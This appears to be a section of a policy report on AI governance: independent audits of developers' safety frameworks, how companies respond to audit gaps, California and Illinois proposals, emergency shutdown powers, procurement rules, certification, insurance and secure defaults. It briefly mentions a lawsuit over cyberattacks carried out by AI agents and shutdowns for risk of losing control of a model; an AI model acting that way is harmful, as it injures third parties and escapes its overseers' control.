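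Audits could give developers evidence that their competitors are following their own safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers define acceptable risk by what competitors have released, so an independent report that a competitor follows its framework removes an excuse for those developers to relax theirs. This only works if the report is public or at least shared among developers. In the cheapest version they outline, a company acknowledges only that a review took place, and a rival would learn almost nothing from that.

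The November 2026 recommendations to California's governor would tighten these rules. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests, keep checking models during development and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the expert panel also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, as in the Gujarat experiment. The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

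The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which would matter little where they are compulsory but would give companies one more reason to skip voluntary ones.

None of these recommendations is law. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that the legislature was due to return on 7 December and that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to override it and considers a court challenge the bigger risk.

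### What happens when a check finds a gap

An audit can show that a developer has ignored its own framework, yet lead to no change. Homewood and colleagues set out three responses that a company could commit to before the audit.

When a review finds problems, there are three options for what the company can do before it fixes them. The first is to let development and releases continue while the company works on the findings. This disrupts the company least and may persuade a reluctant one to accept its first review, but it gives the company little reason to fix anything quickly. The second is to hold back certain actions, such as releasing a model, until the company complies in a few key areas, such as how it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The third is to hold those actions back until the company complies in every area.

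Suppose a framework has ten areas, a company has a 90% chance of complying in each, and gaps in different areas are independent. The chance that it complies in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so under the third response about two reviews in three would hold up a release. If only three key areas count, the chance of passing is 0.9³, or 73%, and about one review in four would hold up a release. If each gap takes four weeks to close, and the company works on all of them at once, the average delay is 2.6 weeks when all ten areas count and 1.1 weeks when only three do.

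Under the third response, missing a quarterly safety meeting would delay a release for as long as skipping the test for biological weapons. A company could also shorten its delays by promising less. With 30 areas, it would pass only about 4% of reviews, and the easiest remedy would be to delete 20 of the areas. Even the most thorough package that Homewood and colleagues suggest therefore covers only key areas.

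The second response has its own weakness, because the company chooses which areas are key and may act only on the findings it accepts. The company also has an incentive to make a quick, inadequate repair so that the release can go ahead. It could reduce both problems by publishing the list of key areas before the review and letting the reviewer decide when a gap is closed, though it could still choose easy areas.

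The Illinois Act takes the first approach: it fines a developer that breaks its framework but does not hold up the next model. Its audits are yearly, but developers release models more often. If an auditor reported in January that a developer had skipped a test on a model released the previous March, customers would have used the model for ten months, and a newer one might have replaced it. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by an event, and a planned release could be one. Reviews before a release would face the kind of time pressure that already affects developers' own tests.

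No developer has tried the three responses in a way that allows comparison, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on practice in finance, aviation and nuclear power. Some of the evidence from other industries shows the risks of giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person noticed a weakness while reviewing cloud security and later used it to reach a bank's data. The Illinois Act lets developers confine auditors to their premises and restrict note-taking, which lowers this risk but makes the audit slower.

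The most drastic Californian proposal would let the state order the shutdown of an AI model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would apply at once while a court reviewed it, whereas at present a model keeps running while officials, lawyers and the developer argue about it. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

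A mistaken shutdown would hurt every business that relied on the model, and the total damage could far exceed the developer's own losses. The power to order a shutdown would therefore suit rare cases with strong evidence. It would not have helped with the alert at OpenAI on 27 June, because no official knew about it. The related duty on developers to show that they can shut a model down would be useful more often. In ISACA's survey, most of the European specialists did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system.

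### Customers that insist on safeguards

In March 2026 California's governor signed Executive Order N-5-26, which aims to make safeguards a condition of selling AI to the state. Vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, according to DLA Piper (2026). Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* describes the order as a use of public purchasing to shape the market, and notes that it binds nobody by itself and works through rules that state agencies write.

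Purchasing rules that require vendors to attest to their safety policies give those vendors a customer who pays for safety, which the market for safety tools often fails to provide. The rules also give purchasing officials a defence if they are criticised for turning down a cheaper product without safeguards. But a vendor can truthfully attest to a policy that its engineers ignore, so the agency would have to test the product or require an audit to find out whether the vendor follows the policy.

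R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* objects that the order sets stringent standards without the analysis to support them. The institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, notes that the same governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 on the grounds that rules should rest on evidence. A purchasing rule is easier to correct than a law, since the state can change the next contract. It can still burden small vendors most, because they have fewer lawyers to write the explanations and fewer sales to spread the cost over.

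Evidence from buildings in California suggests that government purchasing rules can also influence private buyers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied cities that required new public buildings to meet a private environmental standard. Private developers in those cities then adopted the standard more often than developers in comparable cities, and more building professionals trained in it. A city's order creates local experts whom private builders can hire, and a state that bought audited AI might similarly create more auditors. However, the building standard already had a recognised certificate and inspectors when the cities adopted it.

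Private buyers may get a similar benefit from the Illinois audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the new documents will change vendor contracts and the checks companies make before buying. An insurer choosing a model for its chatbot could ask for the latest audit summary instead of writing its own questionnaire. The summary would help only if the insurer's staff read and understood it, and techUK's workshop found that few purchasing staff could interpret the documents developers already publish. An auditor's list of departures from the framework should be easier to use than a model card because it identifies what went wrong.

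Certification is meant to let buyers judge a vendor by asking whether it is certified. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, reliability and harmful output. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025 and also arranges insurance for certified companies. For a manager who fears blame, a recognised certificate can make choosing an unfamiliar vendor as easy to defend as choosing the market leader.

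A certifier that lives on fees gains from passing applicants. TRUSTe's privacy seals show the danger, since sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. A certifier that also shares in the insurance business has a reason to be strict, because it can lose money when a certified AI agent fails, but the strength of that reason depends on who finally pays the claims. The test will be whether certified agents have fewer incidents than similar uncertified agents, and no independent study has yet settled this.

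### Insurance and liability

An insurer can make a safeguard pay for itself by charging less to companies that have it. In the earlier spillover example, the company did not buy a $100,000 filter because it would save the company only $80,000 a year. If the company were also liable for the outsiders' loss, an insurer covering both losses could cut the premium by up to $120,000 for customers with the filter, making it worth buying. Without that liability, the insurer would not have to cover the outsiders' loss, so the discount would be at most $80,000.

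Insurers pass on the cost of whatever liability the law creates, and courts have barely begun to decide how much liability AI developers face. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. A ruling against the company would give other developers and their insurers a figure for estimating their own liability, but a settlement might not.

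Insurers can also decline to cover AI losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the insured company to bear the loss, which may make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion. A cheap policy that covers everything, sold without any questions about safeguards, would do more harm because the company would have less to lose from an incident.

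The nearest precedent is cyber insurance. After losses from ransomware rose around 2020, many insurers began to require two-step login before they would offer cover. Companies that had ignored advice for years had to act before their policies came up for renewal. Insurers could do this because they had claims data and a safeguard that plainly worked. They have little claims data for AI agents and few proven safeguards, so they may start by requiring a list of documents, and a standard chosen early could stay in use longer than it should. Small firms would again find the requirements hardest to meet, although a broker's checklist may be the first advice they get.

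California's SB 813 uses liability to encourage audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A Mondaq article calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This uncertainty weakens the incentive, because a company can't tell how much an audit would reduce its damages. If it expects $200,000 a year in damages, for example, a $60,000 audit is worth buying only if the company believes it would cut those damages by more than 30%.

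An audit could also increase a company's legal risks. Reports under AB 1405 must state the remedies for each deficiency the auditor identified, and the auditor must keep the reports for at least ten years. A plaintiff who obtained a report showing a known fault that the company never repaired would have a much stronger case. That might lead one company to repair faults quickly after an audit and another to decide not to have one. New York City employers faced the same choice over bias audits. A state that wanted voluntary audits could promise that if a company fixes a fault within, say, 90 days, the finding will not be used against it, but this would make some lawsuits harder for people who were hurt before the repair.

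### Safeguards that are on from the start

None of the American laws described here requires AI vendors to ship products with safeguards switched on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products in general to supply them with a secure default configuration, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Microsoft's experience with two-step login suggests that such a rule could work, because it would reach customers who would never have considered the matter.

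The objections to other mandates are weaker for a required product setting. It creates no paperwork for customers, and the vendor bears the cost once for all its users, which favours small buyers. A small vendor can often use a filter that its model supplier has already built. The main danger is locking in a weak standard. A law that named a particular filter would soon be out of date, while one that required only "appropriate" protection would let a vendor switch on weak protection.

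Purchasing contracts can set precise requirements. A state agency could require that a chatbot be delivered with monitoring on, that only a named official can switch it off, and that the vendor record each time someone does. The record would show whether staff kept monitoring on after the first month of slow replies and false alarms. The next agency to buy the product could also use it to see how often the safeguard worked, information that few buyers of AI tools now have.
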